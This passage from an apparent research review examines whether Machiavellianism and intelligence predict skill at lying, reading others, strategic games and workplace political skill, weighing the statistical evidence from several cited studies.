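Offices seem to offer plenty of what Christie and Geis thought high scorers needed: face-to-face contact, room to improvise and emotion. If Machiavellians were good at managing impressions, they should at least be able to impress their bosses. O'Boyle, Forsyth and colleagues (2012), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Dark Triad and Work Behavior*, pooled studies that measured job performance by objective results, such as sales, or by ratings from supervisors, colleagues or subordinates. More Machiavellian employees performed slightly worse, with a correlation of -.07 after correcting for measurement error.

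A correlation of -.07 is too small to make Machiavellians bad employees. We would expect someone two standard deviations above average in Machiavellianism to perform better than about 44 people in 100. O'Boyle and colleagues also found that the correlation probably varies between settings and may be zero or positive in some of them. Machiavellianism was more strongly correlated with misconduct such as theft or mistreating colleagues, at .25. O'Boyle and colleagues explain both results by arguing that work depends on favors and obligations that people expect each other to honor. A colleague who breaks promises can gain for a while, but others eventually notice and protect themselves.

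Job performance is a poor measure of manipulation, though. A salesman who spends his mornings turning the manager against a rival may sell less and still get the promotion. O'Boyle and colleagues mention research in which Machiavellians had relatively successful careers, particularly in loosely organized workplaces, and did less well in more structured ones. This fits Christie and Geis's idea that high scorers need room to improvise. However, O'Boyle and colleagues say that high scorers are not exceptionally successful at office politics, and in their own data Machiavellians with authority did no better than those without it.

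### Readiness to use an opening

Ruth, the invented chemist who dislikes flattery but is decent at bluffing, would probably do badly in the ten-dollar game. Suppose she agrees to split the money evenly with another player. The third player offers her six dollars to switch sides, and she refuses because she has given her word. He then makes the same offer to her partner, who accepts, and Ruth leaves with nothing. She loses because she won't break a deal, regardless of how well she can deceive people.

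If many low scorers play as Ruth does, high scorers can win the ten-dollar game without being any better at deception. They only have to notice that a better offer could break up a deal, and be willing to make that offer. This would also explain why their advantage is so much smaller in the lying games, where the instructions require everyone to lie and scrupulous people have no reason to hold back. A questionnaire about willingness to manipulate should predict success best when people are free not to manipulate.

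But the two kinds of game also differ in that nobody in Wright and colleagues' circles had to bargain, keep a partner loyal or stay calm while losing money. A cleaner test would run the ten-dollar game with two sets of instructions, the usual ones and a set telling everyone to abandon any deal as soon as a better one appears. If high scorers win mainly because they are more willing to switch, their lead should shrink under the second set.

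Some of their success looks like skill. A player can't get into the winning pair without another player's consent, and the high scorers got that consent on good terms. Staying calm when others are upset also helps, though it is hard to say whether this is an ability or just a result of caring less. Scheuble-Cabrera and colleagues cite work by Geis in which high scorers found it easier to ignore irrelevant emotion, a finding that fits the results of the legislature game.

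Machiavellians could also gain a reputation for skill by trying to manipulate people more often. In diary studies, they report telling more lies than other people do. If half of all lies succeed, someone who tells ten a week gets away with five, while someone who tells two gets away with one. The first person gains more from lying without being any better at it. He is also caught five times a week, which may help explain Machiavellians' job ratings.

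The evidence suggests that Machiavellianism is mostly a readiness to exploit opportunities, with some calmness under pressure and at most a modest advantage in deception. How well someone exploits an opportunity may depend on other things, including intelligence. O'Boyle and colleagues suggest that people who want to manipulate others and can reason through the likely consequences may perform very well at work, but they had no data to test this.

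A strong correlation between intelligence and lying skill would be consistent with everything known about Machiavellians' IQs. Even if the true correlation between Machiavellianism and lying skill were .32, the highest value that fits Wright and colleagues' results, intelligence could be unrelated to Machiavellianism and still correlate with lying skill as high as .95.

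## Are more intelligent people better at lying and at reading others?

Few psychologists have measured intelligence and lying skill in the same people, which is necessary to find out whether intelligent people are better liars. Of the three main experiments with adults, the two smaller ones found no significant relationship and the largest found a weak one, but the strength of the relationship was surprisingly similar in all three.

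### Why a liar might need intelligence

Suppose a man spent Saturday at the racetrack but tells his wife he was at the office, and she asks who else was at work. The true answer comes to mind first, and he has to hold it back. He has to think of a colleague who could plausibly have been working on a Saturday, remember the name in case she asks again, and watch her face to see whether she believes him.

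*Are Intelligent People Better Liars?* (Sarzyńska-Wawer, Hanusz and colleagues, 2023) describes a theory of lying with similar steps. A question brings the truth to mind, the person decides whether to give it, and a liar then builds a false answer while suppressing the true one. Both answers have to stay in working memory, the small amount of information a person can hold in mind and use at once. Most lies contain a good deal of truth, so liars have to switch between the two without mixing them up. People who do well on intelligence tests also tend to do well on tests of these abilities. The psychologist Aldert Vrij and his colleagues add that intelligent people are more eloquent, more original and quicker to think of an answer to an unexpected question.

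Lying seems to be hard work in conversation too, as it was in Scheuble-Cabrera and colleagues' button-pressing study. In the game described in *You can't kid a kidder* (Wright, Berry and Bird, 2012), players took an average of 6.5 seconds to start a lie and 4.6 seconds to start a truth. Vrij and his colleagues also found that liars were easier to catch when they had to tell their story in reverse order, presumably because this left them with less capacity for keeping it convincing.

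A task can be demanding without more able people being better at it, if nearly everyone has enough ability to do it. This may be true of most everyday lies, which Wright and colleagues point out are unplanned and unimportant. Research on specific abilities is mixed. In a study by Dominick Atkinson, cited by Sarzyńska-Wawer and colleagues, people with better working memory were more believable, but people who were better at suppressing responses or switching between tasks were not.

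### Lying and catching liars in the same game

Wright and colleagues designed their game to find out whether good liars are also good at catching other liars, and later used it to study Machiavellians. Fifty-one adults played in ten groups of strangers. As in the later experiment, they took turns giving real or fake opinions while the rest of the group judged whether they were lying, and the best liar and the best judge won prizes. Each player told either five lies and five truths, or ten of each.

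Wright and colleagues distinguished two ways a liar can succeed. Suppose listeners believe Anna 80 percent of the time and Ben 50 percent of the time, whether or not they are lying. Neither gives anything away, but Anna gets away with many more lies because she generally seems more honest. The researchers measured detectability, or how well listeners could tell a player's lies from her truths, by taking the share of her truths that listeners believed and the share of her lies that they believed, converting both to positions on a bell curve, and subtracting the second from the first. Anna and Ben would both score zero. The researchers measured Anna's advantage, credibility, separately.

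Players whose lies were hard to detect were also better at detecting lies, with a correlation of .35. Wright and colleagues suggest that people have a "deception-general" ability that helps with both. With only 51 players, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from .08 to .57. Wright and colleagues found the relationship again, at .47, among the 75 adults in their 2015 experiment. Dolan reports that Turi and her colleagues also found it in their 60 community members, but not in their 80 prisoners. Wright and colleagues mention two earlier studies that found no relationship, but people in those studies didn't interact with one another.

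Nobody knows what this ability consists of. It could be theory of mind, since both lying and detecting lies require thinking about what the other person believes. It could also be practice, because someone who lies a lot may learn how lies tend to sound. Wright and colleagues thought they could at least exclude intelligence. Among the players who took a short Wechsler test, none of IQ's correlations with detectability, credibility or the two measures of judging exceeded .184. *Deceptively simple* (Wright, Berry and Bird, 2013), which looks back at the experiment, describes the ability as seemingly independent of both IQ and emotional intelligence.

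However, only 31 players took the IQ test. In a group that size, a correlation has to be about .36 to be statistically significant, so an experiment like this would miss a true correlation of .30 more than half the time. The evidence about emotional intelligence has a different weakness, because it comes from questionnaires in which players described their own empathy and ability to identify their feelings. In their original paper, Wright and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers need to repeat both results.

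### One invented story among three

*Die dunkle Triade der Persönlichkeit* (Michels, 2021) describes an experiment that gave liars plenty of time to prepare. Michels first published it with two colleagues in 2020. He recruited 55 people, mostly German students, and asked each to prepare three stories of three to five minutes about events in their own lives. Two had to be true and the third completely invented. The participants spent an average of 48 minutes preparing, then told their stories on camera. Thirteen raters watched all three and picked the one they thought was false. A participant's lying score was the share of raters who picked the wrong story.

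Michels dropped five people, mainly because several raters already knew their stories. On average, the remaining 50 fooled 61 percent of the raters. If the raters had guessed at random, they would have been wrong 67 percent of the time, so most of these lies were very hard to identify. Lying scores correlated .145 with IQ on the full Wechsler test, which was not statistically significant. Michels concluded that intelligence and lying ability have no meaningful relationship.

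The data can't support such a firm conclusion. With 50 people, any true correlation from about -.14 to .41 would fit the result reasonably well. The participants' IQs also varied less than usual, with a standard deviation of 10 instead of 15, which makes any effect of intelligence harder to detect. Each person told only one lie, so someone who usually lies poorly but happened to think of a good story would get a high score. Nobody offered the participants a reward for lying well, either.

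Michels also tested whether intelligence makes people with dark personalities better liars, an idea close to O'Boyle and colleagues' suggestion about people who both want to manipulate others and can foresee the consequences. Intelligent participants with high Machiavellianism or psychopathy scores were no better at lying than one would expect from their intelligence and personality separately. But detecting a combined effect like this takes a much larger experiment than detecting a simple correlation, and this one was too small even for the simple correlation.

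### Spoken and written lies

Sarzyńska-Wawer and colleagues recruited far more participants, 400 Polish adults aged 18 to 60, and found two controversial topics on which each person had a clear opinion. On one topic, participants spoke for at least two minutes in favor of their real view and at least two minutes in favor of the opposite view, with no time to prepare. On the other, they typed a true and a false statement, spending at least five minutes on each. They knew other people would try to guess their real opinions. They then solved Raven's matrices and took tests of verbal fluency, working memory and task switching.

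Three judges read each statement, with the spoken ones transcribed, and decided whether it was true, so a lie could get from zero to three votes. They couldn't hear a nervous voice, see a participant avoid eye contact, or be swayed by a charming manner. The experiment therefore measured how well people choose their words when they lie, which is only part of lying to someone's face.

After excluding people with missing or unusable data, the researchers analyzed about 320 participants. Those with higher Raven's scores told more believable spoken lies, but the scores explained only about 3 percent of the variation in believability, equivalent to a correlation of about .17. We would expect someone two standard deviations above average in fluid intelligence to tell more believable spoken lies than about 63 people in 100. Raven's scores did not significantly predict how believable the written lies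 were, and the other tests added nothing to either result.

The intelligent participants may have been better at arguing in general, rather than at lying in particular. The statements that judges believed averaged about 270 words, compared with 170 for the others, and had more complex sentences and vocabulary. An intelligent person could well produce such statements whether or not she believed them. The analysis of intelligence covered only the lies, so it can't separate skill at arguing in general from the ability to make lies and truths look alike, though either would help a manipulator.

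Michels found "no relationship" and Sarzyńska-Wawer and colleagues found one, but their correlations were similar, at .145 and about .17. If the true correlation were .17, an experiment with 50 people would detect it about a third of the time at best. Wright and colleagues, with 31 players, were even less likely to detect it. All three experiments are compatible with a weak positive relationship between intelligence and lying skill, and the two null results are very little evidence against it.

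### Whether preparation time matters

Sarzyńska-Wawer and colleagues think intelligence matters most when a liar has no time to prepare. Someone who has to speak at once depends on quick reasoning, while a writer has time to find and fix contradictions, so thinking quickly matters less. They see Michels's result as further support, since his participants also had time to prepare.

This is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. The researchers found a significant relationship for spoken lies but not for written ones, and they did not test whether the two relationships differed. In their model, solving ten more of the 36 puzzles multiplied the odds of a higher believability score by about 1.65 for a spoken lie and about 1.35 for a written one. Both estimates are uncertain enough that a gap of that size could easily be chance, and the result for written lies came fairly close to significance.

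The other two experiments don't help much. Michels's participants had most of an hour to prepare, but the correlation was nearly as high as the one for unprepared speech. Wright and colleagues gave their players only a few seconds, so according to the theory, IQ should have mattered in their game. They found no sign that it did, but with 31 people this is weak evidence against the theory.

Chance also plays a large part when each person tells only one spoken and one written lie. A participant might speak in defense of coal power, which she happens to know a lot about, and then struggle to invent written reasons for banning meat. Three votes are too few to average out this luck. Because of this noise, the true correlation between intelligence and lying skill may well be higher than .17, and small differences between speech and writing are hard to trust. To test the theory properly, researchers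 could have everyone tell several spoken lies and give half the participants ten minutes to prepare.

Research on personality tests also fits poorly with the theory. Cornelia Pauls and Nicolas Crost found in 2005 that more intelligent people were better at faking their answers to match the profile an employer wanted. If intelligence only helps unprepared speakers, it should have mattered little here, because someone filling in a questionnaire usually has time to think and doesn't have to speak. Instead, the faker has to work out what the employer is looking for. An applicant for a sales job might guess that she should seem outgoing, but a cleverer applicant may also realize that claiming to love every social occasion looks suspicious.

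Geiger, Bärwaldt and Wilhelm (2021), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Clever*, found that people who were good at faking answers on a questionnaire also tended to do better on other tests of social and emotional ability. These correlations were small after the researchers accounted for general mental ability, which they measured with tests of working memory. So intelligence is probably not the only thing that makes someone good at faking, but the rest of the skill is only weakly related to performance on other social tasks.

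Results for children are similar in size to those for adults. Sarzyńska-Wawer and colleagues cite a 2021 meta-analysis by Liyang Sai and others, which pooled 47 papers on 5,099 children and teenagers and found a correlation of .13 between lying and executive functions. These abilities to control one's own thinking, such as suppressing a response or switching between tasks, partly overlap with intelligence. Children also get better at both self-control and lying as they grow up, so age differences could explain some of the correlation in studies that mix ages.

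### Choosing to lie

Intelligent people might also lie more often. *More intelligent extraverts are more likely to deceive* (Sarzyńska, Falkiewicz and colleagues, 2017) describes three experiments in which people could choose whether to lie. In two of them, participants in a brain scanner answered yes-or-no questions from eight imaginary speed dates, trying to get each one to agree to a real date. One date might be a devout Catholic and another a committed atheist. A smiling or frowning face showed whether each answer matched the date's views. The instructions said participants could succeed by being honest or by adapting their answers.

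The third experiment began with a game in a Warsaw park, in which teams met characters and completed tasks. Afterward, an interrogator questioned each player about what had happened. Players could earn about 3 euros by telling the truth or about 60 by successfully hiding the details, and most chose to lie.

In all three experiments, most people either lied at nearly every opportunity or hardly ever did, and intelligence helped predict which they would do. If someone with an average Raven's score had a 50 percent chance of choosing to lie, someone two standard deviations above average would have a 78 percent chance. This was mainly true of extraverts, and intelligence made little difference among introverts. The main analysis included only the 102 of 154 participants who had complete data, but a second analysis of 135 people gave similar results.

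These experiments measured how often people lied but not how well, because the speed dates were imaginary and there was nobody to deceive. Sarzyńska and colleagues suggest that intelligent people may lie more because their lies have worked in the past, which would make frequent lying a sign of skill. They also offer a simpler explanation, that intelligent participants saw that lying was the best way to succeed. This second explanation would help to reconcile the results with the near-zero correlation between intelligence and Machiavellianism, since a person can tell an imaginary Catholic date that she goes to Mass and still disagree with a questionnaire item that favors deceiving people.

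### Reading other people

A manipulator also has to understand other people, and one obvious test of this is whether she can tell when they are lying. Most people are bad at it. In a meta-analysis of nearly 24,500 judgments, cited in Wright and colleagues' review, people were right only about 54 percent of the time. The review also cites research in which no single personal characteristic reliably predicted who would do better.

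Part of the reason is that liars give little away. Another meta-analysis in the review examined 158 possible signs of lying, such as a higher voice, and even the signs that distinguished lies from truths were too weak to be of much practical use, so an intelligent listener has little to go on. She might do better if she could check a story against the facts or ask questions over several days, but she can't do either in a game where people give opinions for 20 seconds.

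Intelligence matters more when a test gives people information to work with. One example is Reading the Mind in the Eyes, the photograph test that Al Aïn and colleagues used with Machiavellians. *Eyes and IQ* (Baker, Peterson and colleagues, 2014) pooled results from 3,583 people and found a correlation of .24 between intelligence and scores on this test. Nonverbal intelligence predicted scores about as well as verbal intelligence did, which suggests that vocabulary doesn't explain much of the correlation, even though the answer options include some fairly unusual words.

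Tests of how well people recognize emotions from faces, voices and posture give a similar result. *A meta-analysis of the relationship between emotion recognition ability and intelligence* (Schlegel, Palese and colleagues, 2020) found an average correlation of .19 across 133 samples. Emotional intelligence tests with right and wrong answers also ask people to reason about feelings, for example by predicting how someone would react to a friend's insult. Olderbak, Semmler and Doebler's 2019 meta-analysis of these tests found that understanding emotions correlated with intelligence at about .4, while perceiving and managing them correlated at about .2.

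The correlations with skill are all higher than the one with Machiavellianism:

| What researchers measured | Correlation with intelligence | People |
|---|---|---|
| Machiavellianism, by questionnaire | .02 | 1,901 |
| Believability of a written lie | about .10 | 319 |
| Fooling raters with a prepared story | .15 | 50 |
| Believability of a spoken lie, read as a transcript | about .17 | 318 |
| Reading the Mind in the Eyes | .24 | 3,583 |

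Intelligent people are therefore probably slightly better equipped to manipulate others, though no more willing to. The evidence is much stronger for reading people than for lying to them. However, some of the .24 correlation between intelligence and scores on tests of reading people may reflect test-taking skill, because someone who is good at paying attention and eliminating wrong answers will do better on nearly any test. That advantage would be of little use to a manipulator in conversation.

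Going by the correlations in the table, about 31 in 100 people with an IQ of 130 would score below average on the eyes test, and about 37 in 100 would be less believable than average when telling an unprepared lie.

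## Are more intelligent people better at outthinking opponents in games?

A manipulator benefits from lying believably and reading faces, but she also has to predict what people will do and choose her moves accordingly. Economists study this ability with games that people play for real money. More intelligent players tend to do better in these games, though they don't always use their advantage against the other players.

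### Guessing what others will guess

In the beauty contest game, each player secretly chooses a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two thirds of the average wins a prize. The name comes from the economist John Maynard Keynes, who compared the stock market to a newspaper competition in which readers try to pick the faces that other readers will find prettiest.

People who choose without thinking about the other players might pick any number, so their choices would average about 50. A player who expects this should choose 33, which is two thirds of 50. If she expects everyone else to choose 33, she should choose 22, and if she expects them to choose 22, she should choose 15. Repeating this reasoning eventually leads to zero. If everyone chooses zero, no player can gain by changing only her own number, which makes zero the game's Nash equilibrium.

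Economists call the steps in this argument levels of reasoning. A level-0 player follows some simple rule without thinking strategically, a level-1 player gives the best reply to level-0 players, a level-2 player gives the best reply to level-1 players, and so on. A player who stops at a low level may still be able to reason further. She may have chosen 33 because she thinks everyone else will choose at random, and if she is right, 33 is a better choice than 22.

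### Ten rounds against the same two people

Gill and Prowse (2014), in *Cognitive ability, character skills, and learning to play equilibrium*, gave a 60-question Raven's test to 780 students at the University of Arizona, who then played the game in groups of three. The player whose number was closest to 70 percent of the group's average won $6. Each group stayed together for ten rounds, and after every round the players saw all three numbers and who had won. Some groups contained only students who scored in the top half of their session, some only students from the bottom half, and the rest were mixed. Everyone knew which half each member of their group came from.

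In the first round, the top half chose 42.9 on average and the bottom half chose 43.6, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The gap became clearer with experience. By the tenth round, groups of only top-half students chose 4.3 on average, and groups of only bottom-half students chose 8.2.

A lower number isn't always better, so earnings are a better measure of success. Every group shared the same $6 per round, so earnings can only be compared within the mixed groups. Over ten rounds, top-half students in these groups earned about $21.80 and bottom-half students about $18.20. The lead grew from 27 cents per round in the first five rounds to 44 cents in the last five, even though the two halves chose similar numbers on average. Gill and Prowse think this is because the top-half students learned more as they played. They estimate that 60 percent of the top half moved up a level during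 the game, compared with 28 percent of the bottom half.

To estimate levels over repeated rounds, Gill and Prowse assumed that a level-0 player copies the group's average from the previous round. If that average was 40, level 0 chooses 40, level 1 chooses 28 and level 2 chooses 20. Top-half students averaged 1.97 levels when both opponents were also from the top half, but 1.76 in mixed groups, where their opponents were less able. Bottom-half students averaged 1.63 levels against one another and 1.52 in mixed groups, a difference that was not statistically significant. Only the more able players, therefore, seem to have adjusted to their opponents' ability.

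Failing to adjust cost students money. In simulations based on these estimates, bottom-half students playing one another earned $5.75 less than they would have with the best strategy, and $7.75 less in mixed groups. Top-half students earned about $4.60 less in either kind of group.

This is closer to manipulation than recognizing an emotion in a photograph is, because the players had to use what they knew about particular opponents. But the adjustment was only about a fifth of a level, and the experimenters had told everyone how able their opponents were. Even the top-half students would have earned more by reasoning more deeply, because levels 3 and 4 would have earned the most in every kind of group.

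Gill and Prowse also gave personality questionnaires to 270 of the students. Those who were more agreeable and emotionally stable chose lower numbers and earned more, so outthinking an opponent evidently doesn't require hostility. These traits affected the students' choices a little over half as much as Raven's scores did. Gill and Prowse cite evidence that agreeable people are better at working out what others know, which may help them in this game.

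### Predicting a choice and replying to it

A player can lose the beauty contest because she misjudges the others or because she works out the wrong reply. Carpenter, Graham and Wolf (2012) tested for both mistakes in *Cognitive Ability and Strategic Sophistication*. They had 64 students at Middlebury College play a version with numbers from 0 to 20 and a target of half the average. The students also charted the numbers they expected 19 other players to choose, and the most accurate prediction won a prize.

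The real average was 3.64. Students in the top half on Raven's matrices expected an average of 4.42, while the rest expected 5.81. The top half also replied better to their own expectations, missing the best reply by 0.59 on average, compared with almost 2 for the others.

The better replies may just reflect better arithmetic. Prediction is more relevant to manipulation, but bright students at a selective college could predict their classmates well by assuming that everyone thinks as they do. That assumption would mislead them about people who reason differently.

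Carpenter and colleagues repeated the experiment with 54 other students, who had to keep a seven-digit number in mind while they played. These students had Raven's scores similar to the first group's, but their replies were worse and they expected slightly higher numbers from the other players. The result suggests that mental capacity helps people play well and doesn't just correlate with good play, although having to remember digits isn't the same as being less intelligent.

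Both groups of students also played Hit 15, a game that requires no insight into other people. Two players take turns putting one, two or three chips in a basket, and whoever puts in the 15th chip wins. A player who places the 11th chip is sure to win, because her opponent can then reach only 12, 13 or 14. By the same logic, she should aim to place the 3rd and 7th chips too. The students always moved first, against a computer that made no mistakes, so a single error lost the game.

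When players had no digits to remember, 51 percent of the top half on Raven's matrices won Hit 15, compared with 21 percent of the bottom half. In Hit 5, which takes only one step of reasoning, 97 percent of the top half and 70 percent of the bottom half won. High scorers were much more likely to win Hit 15, but about half of them still lost, even though calculation alone would have been enough to win.

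### When zero is the wrong answer

Following the logic of the beauty contest to the end leads to zero, but Carpenter and colleagues point out that zero almost never wins. In an earlier survey of 422 students, they set the target at half the average, and the winning number tended to be about 10. Someone who had reasoned all the way to zero would have lost to someone who had stopped after two or three steps.

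The same can happen in a group of three. Suppose the target is 70 percent of the average and the other two players choose 20 and 30. If Daniel chooses zero, the average is 16.7 and the target is 11.7, so the player who chose 20 wins. Daniel would have won with any number from 7 to 19. Against two opponents who choose positive numbers, zero wins outright only if the lower number is more than seven eighths of the higher one, as with 20 and 22.

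*How Cognitive Skills Affect Strategic Behavior* (Gill, Knepper and colleagues, 2024) investigated whether practical judgment helps people avoid this mistake. In the study, 141 students at Purdue University played the game in groups of three for five to ten rounds. Afterward, they took a short test of fluid intelligence, similar to Raven's matrices, and a situational judgment test, which describes difficult situations at work and measures how well people recognize effective responses. Scores on the two tests had a correlation of .34, so many students did well on one but not the other.

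Fluid intelligence predicted levels of reasoning better than judgment did. Students who scored one standard deviation higher on the intelligence test reasoned about 0.29 levels further, and the average was about 1.6 levels. The same difference in scores on the judgment test predicted only 0.15 more levels. That effect shrank to 0.06 and was no longer statistically significant once the researchers accounted for intelligence. Most of judgment's apparent benefit therefore probably came from the reasoning ability that both tests require.

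From the fifth round on, students chose zero 9 percent of the time. Among students with the same judgment score, those who scored a standard deviation higher on intelligence chose zero about five percentage points more often, although this increase was only marginally significant. Among students with the same intelligence score, those who scored a standard deviation higher on judgment chose it about five points less often.

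Choosing zero less often isn't necessarily wise. The effect of judgment was strongest when zero would have been a best reply to the opponents' previous choices, which is when choosing it again makes the most sense. Comparing each choice with the opponents' choices in the same round gives more direct evidence. In the later rounds, students chose a number below any best reply 12 percent of the time. They did this about three percentage points more often for each standard deviation of intelligence, and about three points less often for each standard deviation of judgment.

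Gill and colleagues suggest that some intelligent players suffer from a "curse of knowledge". Once these players understand where the game leads, they find it hard to imagine not understanding it. Gill and colleagues are guessing, because they didn't ask the students what they expected from one another. Their guess would fit the researcher who loses her laboratory space because she assumes the dean will follow an argument that seems obvious to her. The study is also small. Intelligent students still did better overall, so the curse probably reduces the advantage of intelligence without eliminating it.

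### Using intelligence to cooperate

In the beauty contest, one player's win is usually another's loss. Many relationships give people a reason to cooperate instead, including those between colleagues who will need each other's help again. Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2016), in *Intelligence, Personality and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, studied such situations with a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players choose whether to cooperate or defect:

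| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 48 points each | 12 for you, 50 for your partner |
| You defect | 50 for you, 12 for your partner | 25 points each |

After every round there was a 75 percent chance that the same pair would play again, so a player could expect three more rounds. A player who defects against a cooperative partner earns two more points in that round than she would by cooperating. But if the partner defects from then on, the first player can expect about 125 points in total, compared with 192 if both keep cooperating.

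Proto and his colleagues split students at the University of Warwick into higher- and lower-scoring sessions by their Raven's scores, without telling them the basis for the split. At first, the two groups cooperated about equally often. As they played more games with new partners, cooperation rose to between 80 and 90 percent in the high-scoring sessions but stayed at about 40 percent in the low-scoring ones.

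Much of the difference came from what people did after both players had cooperated. Students with lower scores were more likely to defect then, taking two extra points but ruining a profitable arrangement. Kindness alone doesn't explain the difference, since high scorers punished defection at least as often as low scorers, and the two groups gave similar answers when asked whether they cooperated because it was right or because it felt good. When the researchers lowered the chance of another round to 50 percent, cooperation was low in both groups, apart from one unusual session. Intelligent players seem to have cooperated because they saw that it would earn them more.

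In other sessions, students with high and low scores played together. Proto and colleagues found that the high scorers cooperated more often and earned more at first, but the two groups' earnings converged by the end. The researchers took this as evidence that intelligent players weren't exploiting the others. However, players had little reason to exploit anyone, since defecting against a cooperative partner earned only two points more than cooperating. An experiment in which defecting earned 90 points would be a much better test.

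Intelligent players may also behave differently when they know how intelligent their partners are. In *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues (2023) showed some players how their test scores compared with their partners'. With this information, higher-scoring players cooperated less in the same prisoner's dilemma, and lower-scoring players more often ended up cooperating alone, which earned them 12 points. The researchers think the higher scorers didn't trust less able partners to see the value of cooperating. If so, their defections could have been defensive, even though they hurt partners willing to cooperate.

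A second game gives better evidence that higher-scoring players used their position. Both players earned points only if they agreed on one of two outcomes, each of which paid one player 48 points and the other 25. When intelligence scores were known, higher-scoring players tried to force the outcome that paid them more. They stopped when the smaller payment was 12 points, perhaps because they expected the other player to resist. Intelligence can thus help people find an arrangement that benefits everyone or press for a larger share, depending on the rewards and what they believe about their partners.

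### Games without secrets

The players in these experiments could not lie to one another, because they typed their choices without talking and saw what the others had done after each round. Someone playing the prisoner's dilemma could win a partner's trust and then betray it, but the partner found out at once. By contrast, an employee who secretly blames her mistakes on a rival may need to keep it hidden for months. The games were also much shorter than that. A beauty contest round lasted about two minutes in Gill and Prowse's experiment, and the prisoner's dilemma games with the higher chance of continuing lasted four rounds on average.

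Charm made no difference either, because the players were anonymous and couldn't flatter, threaten or reassure one another. The games therefore lacked the face-to-face contact and room to improvise that Christie and Geis thought gave Machiavellians their advantage. The players also knew the rules in advance, which people in an office rarely do.

Situational judgment tests are closer to office life, since they describe situations with incomplete information and several possible responses. Gill and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 30,859 people that found a correlation of .32 between scores on these tests and cognitive ability. They also cite research in which supervisors rated people with higher scores as better at negotiation, teamwork and resolving conflicts.

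## Do more intelligent people have more political skill or rise higher?

Management researchers use the term "political skill" for the ability both to recognize the best way to handle someone, such as a difficult colleague, and to win that person over. They have mostly measured it by asking people to rate their own. More intelligent people don't appear to rate themselves higher, yet intelligence has a modest positive correlation with leadership. This contrast may have more to do with the self-ratings than with intelligence.

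### What political skill includes

In *Political Skill in Organizations*, Ferris, Treadway and colleagues (2007) define political skill as the ability to understand other people at work and use that understanding to influence them, for one's own benefit or the organization's. They divide it into four parts: social astuteness (reading people and situations accurately), interpersonal influence (adapting one's behavior to get the response one wants), networking ability (building useful friendships and alliances), and apparent sincerity (seeming honest and free of ulterior motives).

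Political skill is broader than manipulation skill, because much of it is harmless. A manager who notices that an engineer is nervous can use political skill to encourage him or to scare him out of applying for a promotion.

Apparent sincerity is the part of political skill closest to deception. According to Ferris and colleagues, politically skilled people "are, or appear to be, honest", and others don't see their actions as manipulative. *Political Skill*, a research review by Blickle, Frieder and Ferris (2018), describes a study by Darren Treadway and others of employees who flattered their supervisors. Supervisors were less likely to recognize the flattery as a tactic when it came from a politically skilled employee. The less flattery they noticed, the more cooperative and helpful they considered the employee.

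The usual measure of political skill is the Political Skill Inventory, which Gerald Ferris and his colleagues published in 2005. People taking it rate how strongly they agree with 18 statements about themselves. *The impacts of project uncertainty and relationship conflict on relationship continuity*, a study of construction projects, gives examples from a shorter version. Respondents rate how strongly they agree that they have good intuition about how to present themselves, always seem to know the right thing to say to influence others, put a lot of time into networking, and try to be genuine. A sincere person and a skilled hypocrite could both agree with the last statement.

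### The missing link with intelligence

The 2005 paper reports three investigations with seven samples in total. As Ferris and his colleagues had predicted, political skill was not correlated with general mental ability. It correlated at .53 with emotional intelligence and at .47 with political savvy, which means knowing how things really work in an organization.

Two years later, Ferris and colleagues wrote that they expected a modest relationship between political skill and intelligence after all, because understanding other people takes thought. They still considered the two quite different, citing early work by Thorndike on how people can be smart in ways that have little to do with IQ. But Thorndike also claimed that intelligence with symbols and intelligence with people go together.

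A modest relationship would be easy to miss. A study of 200 people would fail to detect a true correlation of .10 about seven times in ten. Based on the research on lying and reading faces, we would expect only a weak link.

A larger body of research examines whether political skill predicts success at work, and *Political Skill and Work Outcomes* (Munyon, Summers and colleagues, 2015) is a meta-analysis of these studies. Blickle and colleagues report an average correlation of .26 between political skill and task performance, meaning how well people do the core work of their jobs. The correlation varied widely, and in most settings the true figure could be anywhere from -.07 to .52. It tends to be higher in jobs that involve more contact with people.

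Munyon and colleagues also found that political skill predicted better task performance after they accounted for the Big Five personality traits and general mental ability. This could be true even if political skill and intelligence were closely related, so it isn't evidence that they are unrelated.

The meta-analysis shows that the political skill inventory measures something besides intelligence, but not how much the two overlap. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability and Job Performance* (Sackett, Demeke and colleagues, 2023) found an average correlation of .16 between intelligence and performance across 153 samples from this century. Suppose that political skill correlates .26 with performance and as much as .50 with intelligence. Among equally intelligent employees, we would still expect someone one standard deviation higher in political skill to perform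 about 0.24 standard deviations better.

Intelligence and social skill may also work best together. Blickle and colleagues describe a 2001 study, done before the current inventory existed, in which employees who scored high on both had the best performance and the highest salaries. A clever analyst benefits less from her ideas if she can't get anyone to adopt them. If so, political skill would be especially valuable to intelligent people, but they wouldn't be any more likely to have it.

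### Can people rate their own political skill?

High scorers on the Mach-IV think they lie well, but the evidence that they do is weak. Self-ratings of political skill might be no more accurate. Someone who regularly annoys his colleagues without noticing may rate his own social astuteness highly. Munyon and colleagues found that social astuteness was the only one of the four parts of political skill that did not predict task performance. It is also the part most like theory of mind, so the result could mean either that understanding colleagues doesn't help much or that people are bad at judging how well they understand them.

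In *Method of assessing political skill for personnel selection*, Weng and Zhao (2024) developed an alternative to self-rating. They asked 28 people with management experience to describe situations at work that had required political skill, and turned these into a test with 17 scenarios. Each scenario has three possible responses, which show high, medium or low political skill. Test-takers pick the responses they would be most and least likely to choose.

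Weng and Zhao then gave both the scenario test and the self-rated inventory to 251 employees in China, and asked one coworker of each to rate the employee's popularity. To imitate the temptations of a job application, they told participants that rewards would depend on their scores.

| | Self-rated inventory | Scenario test |
|---|---|---|
| Popularity, rated by a coworker | .19 | .38 |
| Quality of relationships with teammates, rated by a coworker | .18 | .37 |
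| Tendency to give socially approved answers | .31 | -.03 |

The scenario test predicted coworkers' opinions about twice as well, and people who liked to make a good impression didn't score higher on it. The two measures of political skill correlated at only .17. Random noise can't explain much of this, because each measure gave fairly consistent results by its own standard. If they measured the same ability, their correlation could have been close to .90.

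The scenario test also has problems. Graduate students in organizational psychology wrote the responses to fit the theory of political skill, and a person may know which response is best without being able to carry it out. Popularity also isn't the same as influence, since an office gossip may be disliked and still get a rival fired.

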